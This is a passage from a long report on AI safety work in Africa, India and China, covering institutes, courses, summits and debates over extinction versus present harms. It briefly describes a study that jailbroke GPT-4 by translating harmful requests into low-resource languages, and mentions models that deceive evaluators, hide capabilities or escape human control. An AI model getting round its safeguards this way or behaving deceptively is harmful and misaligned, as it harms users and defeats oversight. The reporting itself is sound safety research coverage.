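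The Hub's plans cover much of what EA-linked groups do, but at a university, which can award degrees. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists two courses at honours level (a fourth year of study in South Africa), one of them mathematical, and free teaching material for the other laboratories in the programme. It also lists quarterly hackathons, a curriculum on AI diplomacy for officials, and workshops on red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. There are places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. Unlike a scholar at AISAR, a student at the Hub could in principle go from a first course to a doctorate at the same university.

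The Hub, though, gives priority to harms that fall on marginalised people, above all women and girls targeted by AI-generated images and disinformation. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the Hub's main work in progress is a register of such harms. Researchers are compiling it in meetings with community organisations and plan to use it to find gaps in existing policy. Adams and her colleagues call their approach decolonial and feminist. None of this is what Hyams means by global catastrophic risk, although a course on testing AI systems would be useful to people working on either kind of harm.

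It is early to judge the Hub by its results. By the time of the annual report, it had launched and begun the register, and some of its members are co-authors of the paper on Africa-centric evaluations that came partly out of ILINA. Its website still lists the courses and workshops as "planned". UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* sets targets of at least six publications, training for more than 20 researchers from seven or more countries, and "tangible influence" on policy in at least two African countries. Anyone can check the publication and training targets, but to make the policy target checkable, the Hub would have to name in advance the bills or strategies it wants to change, because a researcher who attended a consultation can nearly always claim some influence afterwards.

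### An African agenda and a missing institute

A month before the launch, Adams and Shock published a white paper on what AI safety should mean for Africa, with 23 co-authors including Cecil Abungu of ILINA and Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) defines the subject broadly, as the significant threats AI poses to the security of people and the environment.

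They took three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review that governments commissioned, and looked for African examples of each. Their examples of malicious use include the Ugandan police's facial recognition cameras, which activists fear the government will use against its opponents. For malfunction, they discuss medical tools that fail during power cuts. For systemic risks, they describe call centre workers competing with a chatbot at the telecoms company MTN, and the old electronics that end up in a landfill in Accra.

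One of the weaker examples illustrates AI-driven manipulation with the attacks on health workers during Ebola outbreaks in 2018 and 2020, when rumours spread without AI. The definition ranges from stolen military drones to discarded computers, so it gives a government little help in deciding what to do first. Its breadth does have a political advantage, since almost any official will find something in it to care about.

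To find out what governments were doing, Segun and colleagues used the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries that Adams' organisation produces. Researchers in each country look for government policies, government actions, and work by organisations outside government. Of the 41 African countries in the index, 11 (26.8%, the paper's headline figure) had evidence of at least one of these on safety, accuracy and reliability, and only Kenya had all three.

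Segun and colleagues call this "concrete activity", but the standard was low. Part of Kenya's evidence is a passage in a digital plan that calls for a future AI strategy to ensure safety. So 26.8% probably overstates how much governments were doing about the safety of actual systems, and it provides almost no information about catastrophic risk. The data are from the index's 2024 edition. Adams' organisation planned to publish the next one in July 2026, and comparing the two would show whether the number has risen.

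The five-part plan calls on governments to build their AI policy around the human rights of the people most exposed to economic and social harm, set up an African AI Safety Institute, and teach the public about AI. It also calls on researchers to create an early warning system, with tests of AI models in at least 25 African languages, and on the African Union to hold a forum on AI safety and security every year.

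The language tests could start soonest, because a university can build them without waiting for a government, as the team in Goiás did with MiJaBench. The institute would be the hardest to set up. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues say this makes it hard for African groups to run complex tests on the most advanced models. One institute for the continent could at least pool the computing power that exists, but several dozen governments would have to agree on who pays, where it is based and which language it works in. A single willing country could instead start small and invite its neighbours to join.

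In August 2025, Segun and colleagues found that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office, and that still seems to be true in October 2026. Kenya belongs to the international network of such institutes but is represented there by its technology envoy rather than an institute. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, reviewed African governments' speeches, press releases and AI strategies and found a great deal about opportunities and comparatively little about safety. Governments with those priorities are unlikely to fund a safety institute soon.

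In the white paper, Segun and colleagues also made the wider claim that the continent had no dedicated research and policy centre on AI safety. That claim is out of date, because the Hub, which two of them lead, now fits the description. The Hub could do part of an institute's job, such as training testers and advising ministries, but it has no mandate from any African government. It can't require a company to hand over a model, and its money depends on aid budgets in London and Ottawa.

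Interest in the idea extends beyond the Hub. AISSA invited its members to an evening on the white paper, with 45 minutes of silent reading followed by 45 of discussion. People throughout its community kept asking how AI affects the Global South, according to the invitation, *Reading Group & Discussion*. AISSA also has staff who have tested AI agents for the British government, and an African institute would need people with that kind of experience.

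## India: volunteer courses, a summit and the meaning of AI safety

Two communities in India use the term "AI safety", and they seem to have less contact with each other than those in Cape Town, where some of the people who disagree about its meaning also work together. One grew out of effective altruism and the rationalist movement, whose members are mostly readers of certain American blogs who try to reason more accurately and often worry about AI. This community is made up largely of volunteers who run online courses and meetups. The other grew out of universities and civil society groups. It has the government's support and launched an international network at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

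### Courses, meetups and a small fellowship

The volunteer group AI Safety India offered a free ten-week online course in the summer of 2025. Anyone in the world could apply, and the call for applications, *Fundamentals of Safe AI* (2025), asked for six to ten hours a week but no previous experience. Participants would spend eight weeks in groups of five to ten and then two weeks on a project. The organisers thought existing introductory courses taught too much theory, so they added weekly coding exercises.

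Aditya Raj, the course's director, had founded the EA group at the National Institute of Technology in Agartala, in India's far north-east. He had taught EA's introductory course there twice, to 20 people each time, and run a book club for three years. He had learned about AI safety from online courses, including several of BlueDot's. He planned for the first course's best participants to join an in-person research fellowship in India, after which the group would help them write papers.

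Raj, posting as adityaraj, asked for money on Manifund in an appeal called *Fundamentals of Safe AI*. He hoped to get more than 100 people started on practical research. The cheapest version of the course would cost $6,710, with nobody paid. Nearly 90% of that was for software, including subscriptions to two video-call services and $2,000 for automatic transcription, so a volunteer group could probably have managed on much less. For $34,210 he could also pay the staff, including $9,000 for discussion leaders and $5,000 for his own 250 hours of work. The largest budget, $61,710, only doubled the pay and enlarged the reserve, although it was supposed to extend the course's reach.

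The appeal raised nothing, and nobody commented on it. AI Safety India doesn't seem to have published how many people enrolled or finished, or whether the research fellowship ever began. The closest comparison is AI Safety East Africa, another unpaid group, where 22 of 40 participants finished a course that year.

Ankur Pandey had more success with a smaller project. He started one of India's first large rationalist communities in 2010, and in 2013 he attended a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that was among the first to work on extinction risk from AI. He has since founded three software companies and helped with meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to Manifund's *AI Safety for Builders*, he and Soumya Jain, an AI governance researcher, planned a four-week online fellowship in which 20 to 25 people would build safety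 tools in small teams. The funder grantmaking.ai gave them $10,000, or $400 to $500 per fellow, and they set aside half for computing and software.

This suits India, which has many software engineers and few AI safety researchers. But Pandey and Jain planned to recruit worldwide, with extra effort in India and other neglected places, and set no minimum number of Indian fellows. They also worried that teams wouldn't finish, or would build tools nobody needed. They haven't published results yet.

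Contact between the Indian groups is fairly recent. On 4 February 2026, three organisers held an online meeting to compare notes before the summit. BlueDot Impact's event page, *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* (2026), lists 107 sign-ups. The meeting began at nine in the evening in India, a convenient time for people in London or New York. Pandey also helped organise an AI safety mixer at the summit. The number of reports from the two Indian sites at Apart's hackathon that June suggests that many beginners are willing to take part.

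### What the summit produced

The India AI Impact Summit was the fourth in a series of government meetings and the first in the Global South. The series began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the main subject was the danger from the most advanced models. Davison reported in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026) that an estimated 50,000 people came to the main venue, many of them hoping for a job or a grant. Delegates told her that some of the best conversations took place at private dinners, where people from technology companies, development agencies and civil society were less likely to meet one another.

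Eighty-eight countries and international organisations signed the final text, which called for wider access to AI resources and for trustworthy, "human-centric" development. They didn't agree on how to regulate AI. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and that policies focused on safety held back competition.

Rachel Adams, who leads the African Hub in Cape Town, saw India's approach as a "third way" between American enthusiasm for innovation and European regulation. Under this approach, governments would judge AI by what it does for health, farming and schools. This gives poorer countries more say over the agenda, but it doesn't settle what they should do about a model that is useful in all of those fields and dangerous in others.

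The most concrete result was the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, in which leading AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of how well the models work in more languages. Abhishek Singh, who spoke for the government's IndiaAI Mission, pointed out that India has 22 official languages, while developers test most models mainly in English. He didn't mention any penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

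### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The network's founders announced it the day after the companies made these commitments. The five founding organisations are:

- Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group that Urvashi Aneja founded and directs
- the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, a leading engineering university in Chennai
- Adams' Global Center on AI Governance
- ITS Rio, one of the two think tanks that proposed a Brazilian safety institute
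- International Innovation Corps, a University of Chicago programme that works in India.

Aneja described the work as "field building", a term EA groups also use. She meant organisations that study what AI does where people use it and then argue together for changes in international rules. According to Digital Watch, she promised five projects within a year. The network would produce tests of AI in several languages, classify gender-related harms as a basis for recording incidents, write guidance for governments that buy AI, develop better evaluation methods (starting with effects on jobs), and examine whether language models help doctors.

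Rachel Sibande, from the Gates Foundation, gave an example of what such tests might find. In Malawi, a pregnant woman who tells a health chatbot that her waters have broken needs to get to a clinic. Her words, translated literally into English, mean that she has thrown away water. A developer who tested the chatbot only in English might never discover that it misses the emergency.

Doing this at scale is harder. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said that her company would need such tests for thousands of languages, and would have to repeat them because systems change after release. Nobody at the launch explained who would pay for that. Amir Banifatemi, of the IT company Cognizant, said that companies face no penalty for being unsafe and so don't budget for safety. The project on government purchasing may matter most, because a health ministry that refused to buy an untested chatbot would give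 companies a reason to budget for safety.

In May 2026 the network began work on a Global South AI Safety Report. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) says it should appear before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, had suggested such a report at the network's launch. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) makes a similar proposal, on the grounds that too few of AI's harms in developing countries have been documented. The network also asked the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to support independent evaluation, so that governments needn't rely on companies' reports about themselves. None of the five projects seems to have published results by October, though their deadline wasn't until February.

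The network has good access to international bodies. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre at IIT Madras, and Vukosi Marivate, one of the report's two chairs, are both members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to SAPeople's list. Ravindran warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and said they should coordinate instead of competing.

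#### The government's own institute

India launched a national AI safety institute in January 2025. Okolo (2025) called it the first in the Global Majority in *A new writing series*, the introduction to a Brookings Institution series on AI safety. That is true only if Singapore isn't counted as part of the Global Majority. The institute is meant to coordinate work at universities and other partners instead of doing everything in one government laboratory. This saves money and uses existing expertise, such as Ravindran's, but the partners' research may not produce a regular programme of testing.

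The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi mapped these institutes in 11 jurisdictions and warned that countries in the Global South may not be able to copy the existing ones, partly because they lack resources. Singh promised the network all necessary support from the IndiaAI Mission. Aneja said that an Indian body would join its steering committee. The body's name is garbled in the transcript, but she probably meant the institute.

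This support could give the network's findings some influence on policy, but it could also make some of them awkward to publish. Singh said that the government's primary objective was to get more people using AI, with safety as a condition. If the network found that a popular government chatbot gave bad medical advice in Tamil, for example, publishing that finding would mean criticizing one of its own supporters.

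### The case that extinction talk crowds out other harms

Many people at the summit wanted to widen the meaning of "safety". Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* describes a session where two members of a computer scientists' policy council asked how the discussion could move beyond technical reliability to effects on society. Some critics go further and argue that the fear of human extinction does damage because it takes attention and money from people AI already harms.

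The researchers best known for this view are Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Torres, a philosopher, used to support longtermism. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI training in 2023, Gebru and three of her co-authors on that paper replied that the harms of AI are real, present and caused by the companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

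In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres ask why anyone is trying to build artificial general intelligence. Engineers can test a system with a defined task, such as reading X-rays, because they know what it is supposed to do. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything, because it has no such specification. They trace the ambition to build it anyway to a group of overlapping ideologies, including rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. In their view, companies use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for systems that concentrate power and harm marginalised people.

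The historical part of this argument is the most disputed and matters least here. Even if some of the first people to worry about superintelligent machines believed in eugenics, that has no bearing on whether the machines are dangerous. The argument about testing is better, but it also supports people who fear extinction. They would agree that nobody knows how to test such a system, and say this is why it might kill people. Gebru and Torres' remedy, to build systems with defined tasks instead, would please many people who signed the letter that Gebru criticised.

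Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher in Australia, made the objection more forcefully at the online event for the Brookings series. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), he calls AI safety a "technological theology" whose followers ignore present harms and pursue undefined futures. Pacific islands are losing land to the sea while data centres use up water and electricity. He thinks safety means holding companies accountable for this damage now.

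An Indian version of the argument focuses more on work and language. Hindustan Times' *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance*, an opinion piece published before the summit, argues that the government should protect the gig workers who label data and moderate content, often without the benefits of formal employment. It also warns that systems built without local languages could erase indigenous knowledge. The gig workers help make models safer for everyone else, so an AI safety movement that ignored their conditions could be accused of hypocrisy.

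### The case that leaving regions out makes safety work worse

Chinasa Okolo, who edited the Brookings series, agrees with part of this. She writes that discussions of AI safety have concentrated on speculative existential risks and played down present harms. But her main argument is that if the people who build and test AI come from a few rich countries, they will miss ways it fails elsewhere and think it safer than it is. Someone who cares only about extinction could accept that argument.

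Her evidence is mostly about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Several of the best known draw heavily on American law, politics and culture, and most are in English. She suggests adding exams from other countries, such as the West African school certificate or Thailand's medical licensing exam. These would show more about a model's knowledge of those places than about its safety, because a model can pass a medical exam in Thai and still help somebody make a poison.

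Orembo's stronger argument concerns institutions more than models. Many safety rules require a company to publish information about its risks. In a country with working courts, a well-staffed data regulator and a free press, somebody will read that information and challenge the company. Without those institutions, publishing it may have no consequences. A safety rule can therefore fail in a new country even if the model behaves exactly as it did at home.

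The other contributors to the series disagree about what AI safety is for. Grace Chege, of the ILINA Program in Nairobi, defined it as preventing harm to society from frontier AI, including present risks that could grow. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon wrote about how advanced models could help cybercriminals. Hundreds of thousands of people work in large scam centres that criminal groups run in Myanmar and Cambodia, and victims in the United States alone lose billions of dollars a year. A tester in London who guesses wrong about how these groups operate or which AI tools they are likely to adopt will misjudge a danger to people in London. Kraprayoon said that evaluators should learn about both from people in the region.

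This is probably the series' best example of why local knowledge matters to everyone. The series covered Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Oceania and Southeast Asia, but left South Asia for later, even though India was already setting up its institute.

The argument has also reached the EA community. Contributors from eight Global South countries announced a report, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, on the EA Forum in January 2025. In it, they said that including these countries makes international agreements more legitimate and helps adapt safeguards to local conditions. They also recommended regional safety institutes and a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons.

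Local knowledge matters most when the harm from an AI system depends on who uses it, in what language and with what institutions around them. This is true of scams and medical advice, and probably less true of a model that tries to escape human control. Researchers studying whether a model deceives its own developers can also learn a lot without local knowledge.

### Two problems that both sides share

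#### Safeguards in less-used languages

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests using material that is mostly in English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated GPT-4's answers back into English. An attacker who tried several of these languages got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English.

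GPT-4 is an old model, and developers have had three years to respond, so these numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The Brazilian MiJaBench results also suggest that not every failure gets worse outside English. But the weakness matters whichever risk you care about, because a teenager in Durban might get harmful advice in her own language, and a would-be terrorist anywhere could exploit it with a free translation tool. Kraprayoon listed stronger safeguards in such languages among his main proposals, though his own work is about national security.

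The network's multilingual benchmarks could help with this if they also test whether models refuse harmful requests. The companies' commitments in Delhi were about performance, but a model that becomes much better at Tamil may also become more useful to a Tamil-speaking fraudster, and testing only whether it answers questions correctly would not reveal that.

#### Gradual disempowerment

The other shared problem is the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their starting point is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and enjoy it. Voting and the law also help make institutions serve people, but both are easier to defend while the people they protect are useful.

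If AI systems can do most of this work more cheaply, institutions will need people less. A company that refuses to automate may lose to one that does, and a government may feel the same pressure from its rivals. The changes also reinforce each other. For example, companies that earn their money from AI can spend it on lobbying, and a state that collects most of its taxes from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. No single step looks catastrophic, and people may welcome many of them. Kulveit and colleagues class the process as an existential risk because they think it could still lead to a permanent loss of human control.

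The Latin American comparison with economic dependency fits other regions too. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warned that its members could become permanently dependent on foreign AI, some of it trained on their own national data (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Two coalitions of civil society groups were angrier, saying in a joint statement that AI had strengthened "neocolonial structures of development" and that a few American and Chinese corporations controlled over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity (reported in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, 2026).

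A country whose hospitals and courts run on a foreign company's models can't easily refuse that company's terms, much as citizens lose bargaining power when nobody needs their work. Kereopa-Yorke described generative AI as "cognitive infrastructure" that shapes how people experience the world, and thought a country that left it to a foreign power might never recover.

But people who fear dependency often want a remedy that does little to prevent disempowerment. Craig Ramlal, a lecturer at the University of the West Indies, wants each region to secure enough computing power of its own, as countries try to do with energy. If India succeeded and an Indian company built a model that replaced most of the country's call centre workers, India would depend less on Californian companies, but the workers would have no more influence than if an American model had replaced them. They might lose their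 jobs sooner if governments subsidise national models to catch up.

Kraprayoon doubted the remedy for practical reasons. Chips improve so quickly that a national data centre may be out of date by the time it opens, and a patriotic government could leave its citizens with a worse model than they could have bought. Ramlal replied that relying on foreign computers means sending a country's data abroad, and that most governments wouldn't let another country process it. Kraprayoon then suggested negotiating access to foreign computing power, with technical protection for sensitive data. They were discussing which country should control AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people anywhere will control it. A coalition between the two camps would have to work on both questions.

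### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the displacement objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present effects or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about present harms. Whatever they read, participants were more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

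This is good evidence that one worry doesn't simply push out the other in people's minds, but it doesn't address everything the critics had in mind. Reading a few headlines is different from following years of news coverage. Even if readers can worry about two things at once, newspapers have limited space and ministries have limited staff. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in India.

In a 2023 essay on the EA Forum, Erich Grunewald examined new AI policies, internet searches, the social media followings of prominent critics, and the funding of organisations that work on present harms. He found no sign that the surge of interest in the risk of extinction from AI earlier that year had reduced any of these, and some had grown. But interest in all aspects of AI was rising after the release of ChatGPT, so present harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction.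 Grunewald didn't consider any single piece of his evidence conclusive.

The EA-linked groups in India are unlikely to have diverted much money from anyone. Raj raised nothing and Pandey got $10,000. The two communities also have mostly different donors. The Global Center on AI Governance lists the Gates Foundation, Google, Meta and the German development agency GIZ among its partners, while Coefficient Giving and a few similar funders support most EA-linked work. A development agency that funded fewer studies of gendered harm would be unlikely to spend the savings on research into misaligned AI. Displacement is more likely where one budget has to cover both kinds of risk, as at a national safety institute. Counting the institute's projects on each kind of risk every year would help detect it.

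The summits' agenda is a more plausible case of competition, but the people worried about extinction seem to have lost. The Bletchley Park summit was mainly about extreme risks, and about 30 countries took part. By the time the series reached Delhi, more than 100 countries were involved, and languages, jobs and development took up much more of the programme. Critics of the original agenda may see this as a correction, but the people who care about present harms didn't get binding rules either.

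The wish to adopt AI quickly may be an obstacle for both groups. Kraprayoon said that the officials he met in Southeast Asia worried less about what AI might do than about missing out on it. The Centre for Communication Governance noted a worldwide shift from safety towards innovation and warned that it could have repercussions for the Global South, where bias and low digital literacy persist. Kratsios' objection in Delhi applied to safety policy in general, whether about bioweapons or biased welfare systems. Adams, who works on present harms, told Davison that she didn't see why the technology couldn't slow down, which is what the 2023 pause letter had called for.

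In September 2026, fear of extreme risks may even have helped the case for laws on audits, data and the inclusive use of AI. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive had called for slower development. *The door is open*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times, treats this as a chance for India to pass such laws. It also reports that the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had just used one speech at a financial technology conference to ask for safeguards against cyberattacks, misinformation and AI that doesn't share human goals.

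## China: scientists, state institutes and Concordia AI

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models, and some of the country's computer scientists are senior enough to advise its leaders. Even people who think outreach should focus only on the most powerful countries would include China. Yet volunteer groups have played a smaller part there than in any other country covered so far. Established scientists and state-backed institutes have done most of the AI safety work, and a small Beijing organisation called Concordia AI has connected them with researchers abroad.

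### An estimate of ten to twenty people

In spring 2023, a writer in China using the name Lao Mein posted two gloomy assessments on LessWrong, the rationalist movement's main forum. For the first, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), Lao Mein looked through the country's EA, rationalist and AI safety forums and found mostly expatriates and people living outside China, writing mostly in English. Chinese EA members had tried to build a field for more than five years, Lao Mein wrote, "and I see no field". Lao Mein added that the only significant group, Anyuan (Concordia's Chinese name), did no technical research.

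In the second post, *AI Safety in China* (2023), Lao Mein's best guess was that 10 to 20 people in China had a job in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most of them in EA, and that fewer than ten worked on technical alignment. Lao Mein called EA a "toxic brand" and advised people in AI safety to dissociate themselves from it. Lao Mein also argued that funders should stop relying on outreach and pay researchers very well to do technical work, for example on interpretability. Lao Mein expected that the researchers would tell their friends, the field would gain prestige, and officials would start to take it seriously because they listen to experts.

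This needn't have cost much. Lao Mein thought that graduates good enough for a machine learning job in the West would work for about $30,000 a year, though the best earned over $100,000. Hiring ten people at the lower salary would have cost about $300,000 a year, roughly as much as Open Philanthropy's first grant to Condor Camp.

Lao Mein gave almost no sources, as one reader complained, and also hoped to work in the field, so had a personal stake in the advice. The method was a larger problem, because searching EA forums for people worried about AI mainly turns up EA members and would miss, for example, a professor in Beijing who has never heard of the forums.

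Lao Mein knew of only one technical alignment group, CSAGI, whose founder, Zhu Xiaohu, paid for everything himself. In a reply, a member of the group supported the complaint about funding, saying that progress was slow because the group lacked money. The member wrote that the group was using mathematical logic to study "ontological crises", in which an AI adopts a new picture of the world and the terms that defined its goal no longer fit it.

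Other Chinese participants were more hopeful. One, who hadn't lived in China since 2015, had recently given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety. The interview got more than 100,000 views on the messaging app WeChat and only positive comments, and a few readers wrote to say they were interested in EA or AI safety. Another participant shared Lao Mein's frustration with Westerners who don't understand China, but thought the organisers had too little help. This participant said that about ten people had been building the EA community for a few years, and that anyone else able to join them could make a large difference.

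Concordia's staff had argued earlier that interest within China was growing. One of its research analysts quoted a talk from February 2022 in reply to jskatt's EA Forum question, *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* In 2021, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises on national AI policy, had published an article with colleagues about the risks of artificial general intelligence. They summarised possible approaches to alignment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Huang and the chair of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a leading laboratory, had also endorsed the Chinese translation of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, another book on alignment. The analyst admitted that many Chinese safety researchers worked on making systems reliable or easier to understand, and fewer on how to give an AI the right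 goals.

Lao Mein counted jobs, while the analyst pointed to eminent scientists who had other jobs but took the danger seriously, so both descriptions could be accurate. But Lao Mein also claimed that Chinese experts didn't yet think AI risk was a real issue, which was already too strong. Later that May, several leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

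### Selling safety without altruism

Lao Mein thought the trouble with EA was the idea of altruism itself. According to Lao Mein, Chinese people look down on volunteering because they think someone whose time was worth anything wouldn't give it away. Lao Mein's coworkers did find AI risk interesting, and said they might change jobs if a company paid well for work on it.

One reader's explanation was that many Chinese families remember being cheated by sophisticated people who claimed to be acting for everyone's benefit, and so distrust anyone who claims moral authority, though they may not object to quiet generosity. Another reader doubted that culture mattered much. That reader blamed the language barrier and expected a Chinese audience to respond to the arguments about AI much as a Western one does, once somebody presented them competently.

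Some evidence suggests that people in China distrust charities. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* notes that scandals at major charities have damaged public confidence, and that China has for years scored very low on the Charities Aid Foundation's international index of donating and volunteering. Nigeria, by contrast, came first in the foundation's survey of the share of income people give. None of this shows what Chinese people think of EA, which most have presumably never encountered.

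An organiser may not need to settle the question. In the EA Forum discussion, jskatt argued that people can see why AI might be dangerous without wanting to do as much good as possible with their careers. A reader who came to AI through a Chinese introduction to EA would find almost no courses to take next. Translating material on alignment first would therefore be better, and would avoid some of the problems that worried Benjamin Todd in 2018, since a course on alignment doesn't need a Chinese word for "effective altruism".

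A practical warning from the state has since reached a large audience. In March 2026, after China's cybersecurity emergency team described ways to attack the AI agent OpenClaw, the Ministry of State Security published advice titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". According to Concordia's newsletter, also called *AI Safety in China*, the phrase got over a million views on the social network RedNote. The advice was about protecting readers' own data, so they didn't need altruistic motives to take an interest.

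### What Concordia does

Concordia's founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI. His GovAI affiliate profile, *Brian Tse*, credits him with the Chinese version of OpenAI's Charter. *Brian Tse* (2025), from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), describes Concordia as a social enterprise based in Beijing.

Concordia AI, then called Concordia Consulting, organised what it called China's first lecture series on AI alignment. The speakers included the well-known alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, and Concordia translated several works from English to publicise the series. The lectures were for people who could follow technical material, which was closer to Todd's advice to begin with a small audience than to the camps and introductory courses run elsewhere.

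Concordia also explains Chinese AI safety work to foreigners. It published its first report on the subject in October 2023, shortly before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a summary on the EA Forum, says the report is about 160 pages long and covers domestic and international policy as well as technical research. One of Concordia's staff, Kwan Yee Ng, later helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Ng and Tse, introduces the subject by claiming that safety work in China is much further advanced than people generally realise. Concordia knows the Chinese material better than almost anyone, but it also works to bring the Chinese and foreign sides together, so it has a reason to emphasise what they share.

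More recently, Concordia AI has begun to test models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* announces a platform that tracks the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control in models from 15 leading developers. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it said its risk indices had risen severalfold. The platform includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as DeepSeek, so these results describe the industry worldwide, not Chinese companies in particular.

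### Counting papers, rules and tests

Concordia published the 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* in July, along with an interactive website. Its reports track research, policy and company practice, and progress looks quite different in each.

Research is the easiest work to count. Concordia keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier safety, and ChinaTalk writes that Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten of them. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts papers on AI safety in general, but only those in English. Neither count can be compared with Lao Mein's figure of 10 to 20, because a professor may publish one paper on safety and spend the rest of the year on something else.

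Policy is harder to count because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for political risks. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to run *anquan* tests, mainly for politically sensitive content. A tally of Chinese rules that mention safety would therefore include censorship as well as protection against disasters. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the state's approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

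Official documents now discuss catastrophic risks directly. The latest version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, covers models that deceive their evaluators, hide what they can do or take resources without permission. However, an earlier issue of *AI Safety in China* reported that one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

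Company practice looks weakest. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis accepted many kinds of test, from privacy to dangerous capabilities, but not a general statement that the company had tested the model.

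The share would probably be higher for recent flagship models, since the sample goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and Chinese developers may test models without publishing the results. Even so, SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. The framework doesn't require such tests, because it sets no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

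Accidents may be just as hard to see. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains that Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American law has no general requirement to tell the public either. The developer Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

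### A safety institute made of other institutes

China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, traces CnAISDA's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

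Some Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. In 2021 a body chaired by Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, published a science ministry document on AI ethics that called for AI always to remain under human control. The worried experts then gained standing abroad. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and briefed the UN Security Council. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, helped convene meetings where Chinese and Western scientists signed joint warnings.

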